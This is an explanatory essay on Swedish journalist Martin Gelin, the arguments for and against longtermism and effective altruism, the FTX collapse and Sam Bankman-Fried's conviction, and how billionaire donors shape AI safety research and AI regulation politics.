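# Martin Gelin on longtermism, effective altruism and the ideology of tech billionaires

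## Who is Martin Gelin, and what has Gelin told Swedish readers about longtermism and effective altruism?

Martin Gelin is a Swedish journalist and author who writes mainly about American politics and culture. He became US correspondent for the national newspaper Dagens Nyheter in 2011, according to the biography at The Portobello Bookshop, and has also written for The New York Times, The Guardian and Foreign Policy. He also reports on Silicon Valley, where effective altruism and longtermism have won followers among rich donors, and on the political power of its companies. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how money and careers can do the most good. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time.

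Gelin's views on longtermism and effective altruism are hard to establish. A search found no text by him on either idea, on the failed crypto exchange FTX or on the risks of AI, but it did not cover his articles in Dagens Nyheter or published replies to them, so such texts may well exist. He did make a detailed case against Silicon Valley in 2018, four years before FTX failed.

### The case against Silicon Valley

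Gelin's early books covered American elections and parties. *Det amerikanska löftet* (2009) is about Barack Obama's road to the White House, *Den amerikanska högern* (2012) about the American right, and *Den längsta kampen* (2016) about Hillary Clinton. He turned to technology in *Internet är trasigt* (2018), "The Internet Is Broken", whose subtitle translates as "Silicon Valley and the crisis of democracy". His co-author, Karin Pettersson, had run the editorial page of the newspaper Aftonbladet for more than seven years and then studied at Harvard and MIT for a year. *Den amerikanska högern* and *Internet är trasigt* were both finalists for the August Prize, Sweden's leading literary award.

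Gelin and Pettersson each wrote a separate foreword, so we can distinguish their reasons. Gelin recalls a discussion at a New York university shortly after the 2016 presidential election, where historians, editors and political scientists tried to explain the crisis of democracy. They talked about economic injustice, migration and climate change, but nobody brought up the internet. Gelin thought explanations drawn from one country's economy or culture could not account for similar setbacks in places as different as the Philippines, Hungary, India and the United States. He cites a count by Freedom House, an organisation that tracks democracy worldwide, of 133 countries where democracy had weakened since 2006. However, he writes that the internet and social media are neither the only causes of the crisis nor the main ones.

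By then Gelin had been travelling to northern California for years, renting small flats in Palo Alto and Cupertino and going to informal meetings, conferences and product launches. Employees of the big companies told him over coffee about lost idealism and hopeless attempts to change a giant bureaucracy, and some feared they were worsening the problems that troubled them most. His central complaint is that a handful of companies had gained influence over the world order with almost no open discussion of the responsibility that came with it. By 2018, he writes, there was no longer any excuse for trusting Silicon Valley's leaders when they promised to fix what they had broken. Gelin is a disappointed former enthusiast who says he would probably never have become a correspondent without the new digital platforms, and he still thinks the internet could do democracy more good than harm.

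The opening chapter applies the complaint to Burma. Facebook had made a deal with MPT, a state telecoms company, that gave millions of Burmese free access to a heavily restricted internet on which Facebook was one of the few usable services. The number of people online rose from 2 million to 30 million. Extremist Buddhist groups, working with the military police, then used the platform to spread fabricated stories and pictures about the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, and some groups used it to find politically active Rohingya to attack. United Nations investigators drew on 600 interviews with victims and witnesses and concluded that Facebook had contributed to a marked increase in the violence. Gelin and Pettersson add that Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, had received a warning a year earlier, and that Facebook had no office in the country. The UN finding is stronger evidence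 than a study Gelin mentions in his foreword, in which German towns with unusually high Facebook use had 50 percent more attacks on refugees, because that correlation doesn't show whether Facebook use caused the attacks.

Gelin and Pettersson are most interested in the response of the company's leaders, who kept repeating that the more people had the internet and Facebook, the better for humanity. In the month the first reports of genocide reached Western media, Adam Mosseri, a senior Facebook executive, told a conference that he did not believe humanity would, in the long run, regret spreading the internet to more people. Gelin and Pettersson take the episode as proof that good intentions in Silicon Valley do not always bring the results its leaders expect.

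Mosseri's answer loosely resembles longtermist reasoning because it set a present harm against a large later benefit to humanity. But longtermists give a calculation and invite others to check it, whereas Mosseri gave an assurance. It would be a mistake to read a chapter about a social network as a verdict on longtermism.

Gelin has since moved to another subject. His book *Mjuk makt* ("Soft Power"), which Volante published in November 2025, is about how states win influence through culture and ideals. An English edition, *Rules of Attraction*, is due in 2026, according to the Stockholm School of Economics' *Author talk*. Gelin may also have left his American post. In July 2025, a reader on LibraryThing described one of his books as a farewell letter to New York from an author who had decided to return to Europe.

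### How longtermism grew out of effective altruism

Effective altruism began in Oxford with two small charities. Quillette's *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way* (2023) recounts that Giving What We Can started in 2009 to help people find the most effective charities and pledge them a substantial part of their income, and that 80,000 Hours, named after the number of hours in an average working life, followed two years later with career advice. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill led the movement, whose first causes were poverty in the global South and the treatment of animals in factory farms. The philosopher Alice Crary, a severe critic, gives this history in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* and adds that groups with ties to the movement came to direct more than 400 million dollars a year.

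Effective altruism's reasoning owed most to Peter Singer, a utilitarian who has argued since the 1970s that a stranger's suffering matters equally whether it is near or far away. Effective altruists added that donors should compare how much good a given sum does at different charities, and that the differences can be enormous. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) also traces the movement to the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom's work on threats to humanity and to early research on the long-term effects of artificial intelligence at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. Silicon Valley's newly rich contributed money and a taste for evidence-based giving.

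Longtermism follows from these ideas in a few steps. If distance in space doesn't make a person matter less, it is hard to see why distance in time should. If future people count, they may vastly outnumber people alive today. A donor who wants to do the most good per dollar then has reason to look for actions with lasting effects, and few effects last as long as extinction. This is why longtermists are interested in existential risk, Bostrom's term for a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's future potential. MacAskill made the case to general readers in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), which he opens by asking them to imagine living through the whole of the future. The question is then, in the words of Prospect's review, "what choices would you want humanity to make?"

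The early movement could point to effects that researchers had measured, such as the number of children who survive because they sleep under a mosquito net. Longtermists kept comparing causes by the good they do per dollar, but because no one can run a trial on human extinction, they had to use estimates instead of measurements for that side of the comparison.

Crary objects to the comparison itself. In *Doing good in an age of big tech and declining democracy* (2026), she argues that treating charity as strategic investment leads the wealthy to focus on calculable results rather than on the violent history that produced the distribution of wealth. Her concern is with the causes that donors overlook when nobody can quantify them. A defender of effective altruism can answer that a child who would otherwise have died of malaria benefits whatever the donor thinks about that history, but this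 does not quite address the overlooked causes.

### The argument for strong longtermism

Longtermism as defined above is fairly modest, since a key priority can be one of several. Strong longtermism is the bolder claim that effects on the far future matter most in the most important decisions today. The standard defence is *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, both philosophers at Oxford when they wrote it. The paper relies on expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of saving 100 people therefore has the same expected value as saving ten people for certain.

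In one example, Greaves and MacAskill suppose that 1 billion dollars, well spent on AI safety, lowers the probability of an existential catastrophe by 0.001 percent, or one in 100,000. The expected benefit is that fraction multiplied by the number of future lives at stake. Nobody knows that number, so they use three estimates. Their main estimate allows for settlement beyond Earth and for digital minds. The most cautious equals ten billion births a century for a million years.

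| Estimate | Future lives at stake | Expected lives per $1 billion | Expected lives per $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 10^24 | 10^19 | 1 trillion |
| Low | 10^18 | 10^13 | 1 million |
| Restricted | 10^14 | 1 billion | 100 |

The same money could instead buy mosquito nets. If nets save one life for roughly 4,000 dollars, about the right order of magnitude for a very good charity, then 1 billion dollars saves 250,000 people and 100 dollars saves a fortieth of a person. Even on the restricted estimate, spending the money on AI safety is 4,000 times better. The two would be equally effective if the spending on AI safety reduced the risk by only one in 400 million. This is why a tiny cut in the risk of extinction can outweigh a large and certain benefit now, and why longtermists are seldom persuaded by the objection that their probabilities are rough.

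One stronger objection to the argument is that the spending might not lower the risk at all. Research meant to make AI safe might also hasten the arrival of dangerous systems. The conclusion holds even if the estimated benefit is wrong by a factor of 1,000, but it reverses if the spending does more harm than good. If a donor cannot tell which effect is larger, multiplying by 10^14 doesn't help, because it magnifies the possible harm as much as the possible good.

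The expected value rule is also weak when probabilities become minute. On the main estimate, the break-even reduction in the risk of losing the future is about one in four quintillion. Anyone who applies the rule without limit must let 250,000 people die for a reduction slightly larger than that. Philosophers call this fanaticism, and many take it as a sign that the rule is flawed. Greaves and MacAskill take the worry seriously. Their best reply is that the probabilities in their actual examples are far larger. One in 100,000 is small, but people buy insurance against less likely events.

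The argument also depends on counting people who will never exist if humanity dies out. On one common view, an act is bad only if it is bad for someone, and a person who is never born loses nothing. Extinction would still be terrible for everybody alive, but the 10^24 would drop out of the calculation. Greaves and MacAskill answer that some choices, such as preventing a lasting tyranny, affect how well future people live without affecting whether there are any. This answer preserves part of the argument but not the figures in the table, which depend on lives that extinction would prevent.

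Even a reader who accepts all of this need not conclude that the far future should govern every decision. Greaves and Tarsney (2023) point out in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that the standard case covers only a few risks and a few choices. It also concerns the value of spending a little more on those risks now, and the next billion dollars may do less good than the last. They then ask whether the argument extends to other projects, including faster economic growth, settling space, improving moral values and institutions, and investing money now to give away later. Much of the dispute over longtermism is about this wider version, and critics and defenders often misunderstand each other because they have different versions in mind.

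### What Swedish readers could already know

These ideas had ties to Sweden. Bostrom is Swedish by birth, and the institute he founded at Oxford in 2005 was studying threats to humanity some years before effective altruism had a name. Another Swede, Anders Sandberg, worked there for many years. Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, wrote about the dangers of advanced AI for a Swedish audience in *Tänkande maskiner* (2021). MacAskill's book is available in Swedish as *Vad framtiden förtjänar*, so readers can check his argument without relying on a journalist's summary.

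The Swedish philosopher Ingmar Persson is also among the objectors. In *On the prospects of longtermism* (2024), he and Julian Savulescu dispute two of MacAskill's arguments. The paper appeared in English in a bioethics journal, and its tone has little in common with that of the Swedish press.

Writers in Swedish have argued largely about whether to believe the people who issue warnings about AI. Sandberg, in *AI-kapplöpningen definierar vår framtid*, an essay for the Royal Swedish Academy of Engineering Sciences, urges Swedish decision-makers to take the leaders of Silicon Valley's AI companies seriously when they say that the technology may soon upend the labour market and change the conditions of human life. Mikael Gullström, a columnist for the business site Dagens PS, draws the opposite conclusion in *Domedagen är AI-branschens bästa säljargument* ("Doomsday is the AI industry's best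 sales argument", 2026). He remarks that researchers at the AI company Anthropic were warning of human extinction in the same week that the company was preparing the largest stock market listing in history. Von Malmborg's essay *De superrika jagar evigt liv* (2026), published four days later, is harsher still and places tech billionaires in an ultra-radical right alongside Christian apocalyptic belief and Donald Trump.

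## What does the fall of Sam Bankman-Fried show about effective altruism?

Sam Bankman-Fried founded the crypto exchange FTX and promised most of his fortune to effective altruist causes. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a jury later found that he had defrauded its customers, investors and lenders of billions of dollars. Some critics blame the movement's ideas and others blame its institutions. Most effective altruists reply that he broke moral rules they had always defended.

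### From a lunch at MIT to the Future Fund

Bankman-Fried was a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology when he had lunch with William MacAskill in 2012. He was already a utilitarian and was thinking of working on animal welfare. MacAskill suggested earning to give, which means choosing a highly paid career to donate much of the income. The reasoning is that one well-paid trader can cover the salaries of several charity workers. Bankman-Fried joined the trading firm Jane Street after graduating and gave away about half his pay.

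He left in 2017 and started Alameda Research, a crypto trading firm whose early staff and lenders included many effective altruists. In 2019 he opened FTX, an exchange where customers could deposit money and trade for themselves. Keeping the two businesses separate mattered because FTX held money for its customers, while Alameda made bets for its owners. In 2022, the host of Pushkin's *Sam Bankman-Fried Wants to Save the World* put Bankman-Fried's wealth at more than 20 billion dollars and his donations at hundreds of millions.

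The FTX Foundation launched the Future Fund in February 2022 to pay for longtermist projects. It planned to spend at least 100 million dollars, and perhaps as much as 1 billion, in the first year. The philosopher Nick Beckstead ran it, with MacAskill as an unpaid adviser. By the end of June the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about 132 million dollars. AI was one of its main areas of funding. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, received about 6.5 million dollars of FTX money that year, and in September the fund offered prizes of up to 1.5 million dollars for arguments that would change its staff's estimates of the danger from AI. FTX also made a commercial investment of 500 million dollars in the AI company Anthropic.

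### How FTX used its customers' money

FTX automatically closed the positions of ordinary customers whose losses grew too large, but it exempted Alameda. Gary Wang, who co-founded FTX, testified that its software let Alameda's balance fall below zero and gave the firm a credit line of 65 billion dollars. Many customers also wired their deposits to bank accounts that Alameda controlled, so Alameda could spend their money without asking them. When crypto prices fell in the spring of 2022 and Alameda's lenders wanted their loans back, Alameda repaid them out of FTX deposits. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, testified that she drew up seven versions of its balance sheet for a worried lender and that Bankman-Fried chose one that hid the borrowing.

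On 2 November 2022 the news site CoinDesk reported that much of Alameda's wealth consisted of FTT, a token FTX had created. Four days later the head of the rival exchange Binance announced that it would sell its FTT. Customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, FTX could not pay them, and it filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. At Bankman-Fried's sentencing, Judge Lewis Kaplan put the losses at about 8 billion dollars for customers, 1.7 billion for investors and 1.3 billion for lenders (Neumeister, 2026, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*).

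The run on FTX would not have ruined the exchange if it had kept its customers' deposits as it promised, but Bankman-Fried still calls the collapse a run on the bank. A New York jury convicted him on all seven counts in November 2023, and Judge Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison the following March, according to the Washington Examiner's *Appeals court upholds fraud conviction of Sam Bankman-Fried* (2026). Kaplan also found that he had repeatedly lied under oath.

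### The appeal, the pardon request and repayment

A federal appeals court upheld Bankman-Fried's conviction on 12 June 2026. He had argued that the jury should have heard evidence that his investments were sound and that investors would eventually get their money back. The judges replied that he had defrauded customers as soon as he moved their money to Alameda, even if he strongly believed he might return it (ABC News, *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court*, 2026). Molly White, who writes a newsletter about crypto, explains that the Supreme Court had weakened his case in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025). Under that ruling, a person who lies to get someone's money commits fraud even if the victim ends up no poorer.

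Bankman-Fried has two remaining hopes of release. In September he asked the Supreme Court to review his conviction and an order to forfeit $11.02 billion. The government's reply was due on 16 November, and as of late October the court had not set a date to decide whether to take the case, according to EconoTimes' *Bankman-Fried’s $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* (2026). He has also applied to Donald Trump for a pardon. In June, Republican senator Cynthia Lummis and Democratic senator Ruben Gallego introduced a resolution opposing a pardon, according to Grigera Naón's *Sam Bankman-Fried’s pardon faces bipartisan pushback in Congress* (2026).

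Most customers with accepted claims have since received more than the face value of their claims. FTX (2026) announced a fifth payout, of about 900 million dollars, for 31 July. That brought the total to 105 percent of accepted customer claims, although some claims are still in dispute. The percentage overstates how much customers recovered, because the bankruptcy court valued each claim at prices from 11 November 2022, when the crypto market was close to its low. Someone with one bitcoin had a claim of roughly 17,000 dollars and has received about 18,000, but the price of a bitcoin passed 100,000 dollars in December 2024.

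Among FTX's investments, the Anthropic shares had the largest gap between their sale price and what they might have been worth. The bankruptcy estate sold them in 2024 for about $1.3 billion. EconoTimes calculates in *FTX Estate’s Anthropic Sale Returned $1.3 Billion; Stake Would Be $117.6 Billion* (2026) that the stake would be worth $117.6 billion before dilution at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, which investors were discussing this autumn. FTX's customers had never agreed to own shares in an AI company and would have borne the loss if it had failed, although anyone who judges an act only by its results might find the rise in value a partial excuse.

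### A bet on the whole world

Ten months before the collapse, in *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism*, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Bankman-Fried whether a utilitarian should be neutral about risk, caring only about expected value, when the welfare of society is at stake. Bankman-Fried said yes, and that he felt very strongly about it. Cowen then described a game with a 51 percent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 percent chance of losing everything, and asked whether he would play it and keep playing, double or nothing.

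Each round multiplies the expected value of the world by 0.51 × 2, or 1.02. After *n* rounds the expected value is 1.02^*n*, but the chance that anything is left is 0.51^*n*.

| Rounds | Chance that anything survives | Value if it survives (today = 1) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 32 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 20 | 0.00014% | about 1 million | 1.49 |

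The average keeps rising because the best outcome keeps getting better, even as it becomes less likely. Someone who cares only about the average therefore never has a reason to stop betting, even though they are certain to lose everything if they never stop.

Most people would refuse even the first round. Many think a second Earth would add less than the first one is worth, just as a second house is worth less to a family than its first. The game also risks the lives of billions of people who haven't agreed to play, for the sake of others who wouldn't miss existing if they were never created. And nobody can play it often enough for the average result to mean much, because a single loss ends the game.

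Marginal Revolution's *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (2024) reprints two doubts that Bankman-Fried raised. If the two Earths were in the same universe, he said, humanity might have settled the second one anyway, so the copy would not double the value. He also wondered how a player could know that the offer was genuine. Cowen told him to set such doubts aside and asked whether he would end up gambling the world out of existence. Bankman-Fried answered that he might instead end up with an enormously valuable world.

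Bankman-Fried was answering a thought experiment, and philosophers accept strange conclusions in thought experiments without acting on them. But he had applied similar reasoning to money. He imagined, in a Twitter thread from December 2020, someone with 100,000 dollars and a 10 percent chance of winning 10,000 times the stake. The Kelly criterion, a standard formula for making money grow over many bets, recommends staking about 10,000 dollars. Bankman-Fried said he would stake more like 50,000, because he planned to give the money away and thought the good done by each dollar hardly declined as the sums grew. He later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that people trying to help the world would probably be over-represented among the most successful people, and perhaps also among the least successful.

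The reasoning makes sense for a small donor. If thousands of people fund a cause, one of them can gamble and lose without doing it much harm. But by the spring of 2022 Bankman-Fried was the largest single source of money committed to effective altruist and longtermist projects, as Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours said when introducing him on its podcast. Charities had hired staff and made plans relying on his promises. Losing that much money was bound to hurt the causes he wanted to help, so he had good reason to be cautious even by his own ethical views.

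### Did the philosophy lead to the fraud?

To gamble with other people's deposits, Bankman-Fried needed both a taste for risk and a belief that a large enough benefit could justify deceiving the depositors. The critics' best evidence that he believed this comes from the trial. Ellison testified that he called himself a utilitarian and did not think that rules against lying and stealing fitted into that view. She said he cared about doing whatever produced the most good. She also recalled him saying that he would accept a coin toss that might destroy the world if the other outcome made it more than twice as good.

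Ellison had pleaded guilty and hoped for a lighter sentence, so she had a reason to help the prosecution. But her account of the coin toss matches what Bankman-Fried had told Cowen in public, long before he faced criminal charges. Kaplan also took her account seriously. At the sentencing, he described Bankman-Fried as a man who had weighed the chance of getting caught against the possible gain, and he thought there was a real risk that Bankman-Fried would do something very bad again.

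MacAskill condemned the fraud on the day FTX filed for bankruptcy and pointed to passages in *What We Owe the Future* where he had warned against doing harm to achieve a good outcome. Two months earlier, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had published an essay on the dangers of trying to maximise any single thing. 80,000 Hours had also advised its readers against taking seriously harmful jobs to donate the pay. The movement had therefore issued these warnings before the scandal. Thousands of other people have earned to give without stealing, and Bernard Madoff ran a larger fraud with no moral theory.

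A critic can accept all of this and still find the warnings too weak, because many of them recommend honesty on the grounds that deceit usually turns out badly. A clever person can then decide that the present case is an exception, and people are especially bad at judging exceptions that would benefit them. Effective altruists can avoid this problem by holding that fraud is wrong whatever its results, which is compatible with the movement's basic aim. The criticism therefore applies to a strict form of utilitarianism that has been influential within effective altruism, rather than to comparing charities by how much good they do.

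It is also unclear how far Bankman-Fried believed his own philosophy. A few days after the bankruptcy, in messages to the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper, he seemed to agree that his talk about ethics had mostly been a front. The appeals court found that he had spent customers' money on property, political donations and investments, which doesn't look much like a plan to steal from the rich to help the poor. The prosecutors did not have to prove why he did it. Their evidence establishes that he lied and took the money, and Ellison's testimony makes it likely that his version of utilitarianism made this easier for him. But the evidence doesn't show that he stole in order to give the money away, or that effective altruism taught him to steal.

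### Warnings, and what the movement changed

The most important account of what the movement's leaders knew, which was not the subject of the trial, is Charlotte Alter's report in Time in March 2023. Alter found that former colleagues of Bankman-Fried had warned several leaders, including MacAskill, Beckstead and Karnofsky, about his conduct years before the collapse. Much of Alameda's staff had walked out in 2018 after a dispute over his honesty and management. The warnings could not have been about the theft of FTX's deposits, because FTX did not exist yet, but they gave the movement a reason to check his character before it made him its model donor. In March 2022, MacAskill still vouched for him in text messages to Elon Musk, whom Bankman-Fried was interested in helping to buy Twitter.

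Leaders of the movement can fairly say that professional investors with far more access to FTX's accounts also missed the fraud. But unlike the investors, who had only put in money, the movement had lent Bankman-Fried its good name. Its charities were also poorly placed to judge him. Beckstead and MacAskill, who helped to give away FTX's money, both sat on boards of Effective Ventures, the legal parent of several organisations that received some of that money.

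The Future Fund's team resigned on 10 November 2022, warning that the fund would probably be unable to pay many grants it had promised. A week later 80,000 Hours added a note to its podcast saying it no longer endorsed Bankman-Fried as an example. Effective Ventures hired a law firm, Mintz, which found no evidence that anyone at the charity had known of the fraud, although the charity published only a summary of the findings. Effective Ventures agreed to pay the FTX estate about 26.8 million dollars, equal to everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. MacAskill and Beckstead left its boards, and it decided to turn its projects, including 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can, into independent organisations.

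Separate boards make it less likely that the same few people will both hand out a donor's money and run the charities that receive it, but they don't increase the number of large donors. After FTX collapsed, longtermist projects depended even more on the remaining wealthy funders.

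## Do billionaires decide which AI risks get attention?

A few rich donors pay for much of the research on AI catastrophe, and their money has influenced which problems researchers study. They have less influence over politicians, because other billionaires spend heavily against the laws that safety campaigners want. There is also little sign that talk of extinction makes the public care less about the harm AI does now. Critics often treat these questions as one when they accuse billionaires of using longtermism to turn the AI debate to their own advantage. Gelin earlier made a similar complaint about the unexamined power of technology companies, but he was writing about social media.

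### Who pays for AI safety

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru wrote that "research priorities follow the funding" in Wired's *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (2022), published less than three weeks after FTX filed for bankruptcy. Gebru is a leading figure in AI ethics, a research community that works mainly on present harms such as bias. AI safety is a separate community, best known for work on loss of control and catastrophe. Gebru named seven wealthy men who had committed money to preventing an AI apocalypse, including Elon Musk, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. As one example of the influence of funding, she cited a safety workshop at a leading machine learning conference. The workshop advertised 100,000 dollars in prizes for the best papers and named Bankman-Fried's Future Fund as its sponsor.

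The sums have since grown much larger. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, have given away more than 5 billion dollars through their foundation, Good Ventures, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. The foundation has no staff, so the couple work with Coefficient Giving, a funder they co-founded under the name Open Philanthropy. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the head of Coefficient Giving's AI and biosecurity grants says it committed 168 million dollars to AI safety and security in 2024 and 351 million in 2025, and expects it to commit more than 1 billion in 2026. One grant to a new research organisation called Resolution is worth 160 million, nearly as much as the 2024 total.

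Most of this money comes from one couple, through Good Ventures. Coefficient directed more than 1 billion dollars to all its causes in 2025, and other donors supplied a little over 200 million of it, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Coefficient has also cut the number of people who must agree to a grant, so that a typical one now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. It approved an initial 10 million dollars for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation. Moving quickly makes sense if dangerous systems may arrive within a few years, as Coefficient thinks, but requiring so few approvals also lets two employees of one funder decide whether a research institute opens.

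Tallinn gives less and distributes it differently. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists about 34 million dollars for his 2025 round, in which he and a group of advisers estimated how much good each applicant would do with extra money. About 45 percent of the money went to applicants whose stated aims included fairness, freedom or both.

Musk's gifts are smaller than his fame in the field suggests. In 2015 he gave 10 million dollars to the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that Tallinn helped to found, which passed much of it on as research grants. The media scholar Asher Kessler (2024), in *Longtermism, Big Tech, and the Rebalancing of Historical Time*, mistakenly writes that the money went to Bostrom's institute at Oxford. Crary (2026), in *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, puts Musk's gifts to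 the Future of Life Institute at 14 million dollars and contrasts them with the 650 million that Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave it in 2021.

Besides papers, donors have funded staff and training. Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico in October 2023 that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, backed by Open Philanthropy, was paying the salaries of AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Coefficient's chief executive also writes that former trainees of MATS, a research programme it has funded since 2019, make up a meaningful share of the safety staff at some of the largest AI companies and government institutes. This funding gives officials advisers who already think catastrophe is a serious possibility, though it doesn't show that the trainees follow a donor's instructions. No comparable donor has trained as many people who specialise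 in bias or labour rights.

Gebru's claim about research therefore holds up well, although work on present harms has rich backers too. Her Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) started with money from large foundations, including George Soros's. In October 2025 ten American foundations, including the eBay founder's Omidyar Network, promised 500 million dollars over five years for AI that serves ordinary people. This is about 100 million a year, a tenth of what Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. Coefficient has also offered 10 to 30 million dollars for work on how AI will affect health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries, according to Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026). The offer is evidence that Coefficient cares about people alive now, but it is small compared with the grants for preventing catastrophe.

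### Billionaires against regulation

Investors who want fewer rules for AI have put money into elections. Leading the Future is a super PAC, an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums. It started in August 2025 with commitments of more than 100 million dollars from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state bill on the safety of the most advanced models. Meta set up its own super PACs. On the other side, Anthropic gave 20 million dollars in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

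These quarrels are between very rich people, some of whom have changed sides. The donors Gebru listed in 2022 included the investor Peter Thiel, who had supported early research on AI risk. By 2025 Thiel was giving lectures in which he compared people who want to stop AI to the Antichrist. In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause by AI laboratories, and he founded his own AI company the same year. In 2024 he supported a California AI safety bill that Andreessen Horowitz opposed and the governor vetoed.

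Marc Andreessen, the firm's co-founder, made a version of the critics' charge in a 2023 essay. He wrote that AI safety experts and AI ethicists are paid to be doomers, and that some company leaders call for regulation because it would protect them from competitors. A billionaire's backing is a reason to check an argument, but it can't settle which side is right, because billionaires are behind both the warnings about AI and the attacks on those warnings.

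### What TESCREAL means

Although the billionaires quarrel, Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, think the two camps share a deeper creed, which they call TESCREAL after seven overlapping ideologies. Torres explains the acronym in the Truthdig article *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. The central ideology is transhumanism, the hope of using technology to turn people into something better than human. Extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism are variations on it. Rationalism is a community that formed around the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and tries to improve human reasoning. The other two are effective altruism and longtermism.

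According to Torres, these movements share a vision of trillions of people, many of them digital, living among the stars, and see a superintelligent machine as the quickest way there. Doomers such as Yudkowsky fear that the machine will kill everyone first, whereas accelerationists such as Andreessen think that unlikely and consider building it a moral obligation. Torres argues that both assume advanced technology is the way to utopia. In the paper behind the acronym, Gebru and Torres trace the goal of building such machines to the Anglo-American eugenics movement and argue that talk of "safety" helps companies to avoid accountability, according to DAIR's summary, *The TESCREAL Bundle*.

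Many of the personal links are real. Tallinn invested early in DeepMind, Bostrom and Yudkowsky were on the same Extropian mailing list in the 1990s, and Musk called MacAskill's book a close match for his own philosophy. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan grants that the label helps outsiders see assumptions that people in Silicon Valley rarely state, but objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the beliefs as if they held them all. Plenty of effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman or settle space.

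Torres's definition makes the problem worse, because it counts anyone with links to more than one of the seven movements. An effective altruist who buys mosquito nets and also wants to prevent pandemics for the sake of future generations would qualify, since that person has ties to both effective altruism and longtermism. If Yudkowsky and Andreessen share a creed, it also can't explain why one wants to stop AI research and the other wants to speed it up, which is the disagreement lawmakers have to deal with. Torres accepts that Microsoft and Google are also after profit. Profit alone may explain why they build AI.

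### Does longtermism serve the rich?

Crary's argument about interests, which doesn't depend on the acronym, is that longtermism presents building human-level AI as humanity's most important philanthropic project, so a company's data centres and products begin to look like gifts to the world. Musk has said of his businesses, "They are philanthropy." In *The toxic ideology of longtermism* she adds that longtermists don't discuss the economic system that enriched their donors. Donors can then think of themselves as saviours of the world without asking whether they helped cause its problems.

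Kessler is more concerned with how longtermists value people. He argues that if nearly all value lies in the future, a person alive today matters mainly for their effect on it. His most damaging example is a passage from Nick Beckstead's 2013 doctoral thesis, which suggests that saving a life in a rich country may be substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, because people in rich countries innovate and produce more. Kessler leaves out a note Beckstead later added. Crary reports that in it Beckstead denied that lives in rich countries are intrinsically more valuable and wrote that public health should generally put worse-off countries first. She replies that he never disowned the reasoning, and she is right that the note changes the policy but not the premise that led to the passage.

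People can indeed use this arithmetic to excuse almost anything. Kessler quotes Bostrom's estimate that cutting existential risk by "one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point" is worth a hundred billion times a billion human lives. That reduction is 10^-20, so the estimate requires at least 10^40 future lives. On Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate of 10^14, the same reduction is worth a millionth of one life. Bostrom's result therefore depends on space settlement or digital minds, and a longtermist who expects neither can reject it.

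Bostrom's reasoning can justify mass killing even with smaller numbers, as the Chalmers mathematician Olle Häggström showed in *Here Be Dragons* (2016). He imagines that the CIA tells the American president about a lunatic somewhere in Germany who has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity. A president who followed Bostrom's reasoning might decide to kill everyone in Germany with nuclear weapons. The reasoning favors the attack even with the restricted estimate of 10^14 lives, because a millionth of that is 100 million, more than Germany's population of about 84 million. One reply, which may be true, is that a nuclear attack would itself raise the risk of extinction by more than one in a million, but most people think the attack would be wrong for a simpler reason. Häggström wrote that he felt extremely uneasy at the thought of politicians taking the calculation literally.

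Häggström is nevertheless one of Sweden's best-known defenders of AI safety. He signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, and *Tänkande maskiner* covers unemployment and autonomous weapons as well as loss of control. His position is hard to reconcile with critics' claim that fear of AI is a product of longtermist calculations, because he criticized those calculations years before Torres did and remained worried about AI.

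If only the roughly 8 billion people alive today count, spending 1 billion dollars on AI safety would save 80,000 expected lives at Greaves and MacAskill's risk reduction of one in 100,000. Spending it on mosquito nets would save 250,000, about three times as many. The two would be equal if the money spent on AI safety lowered the risk by one in 32,000. Nobody can measure such a reduction, but the odds are no longer absurd, and the choice depends on how dangerous AI is and how much research can help. Brennan likewise sees the disagreement between Torres and longtermists as mainly factual. People who expect AI to threaten humanity within 30 years will worry about it whatever they think about the distant future.

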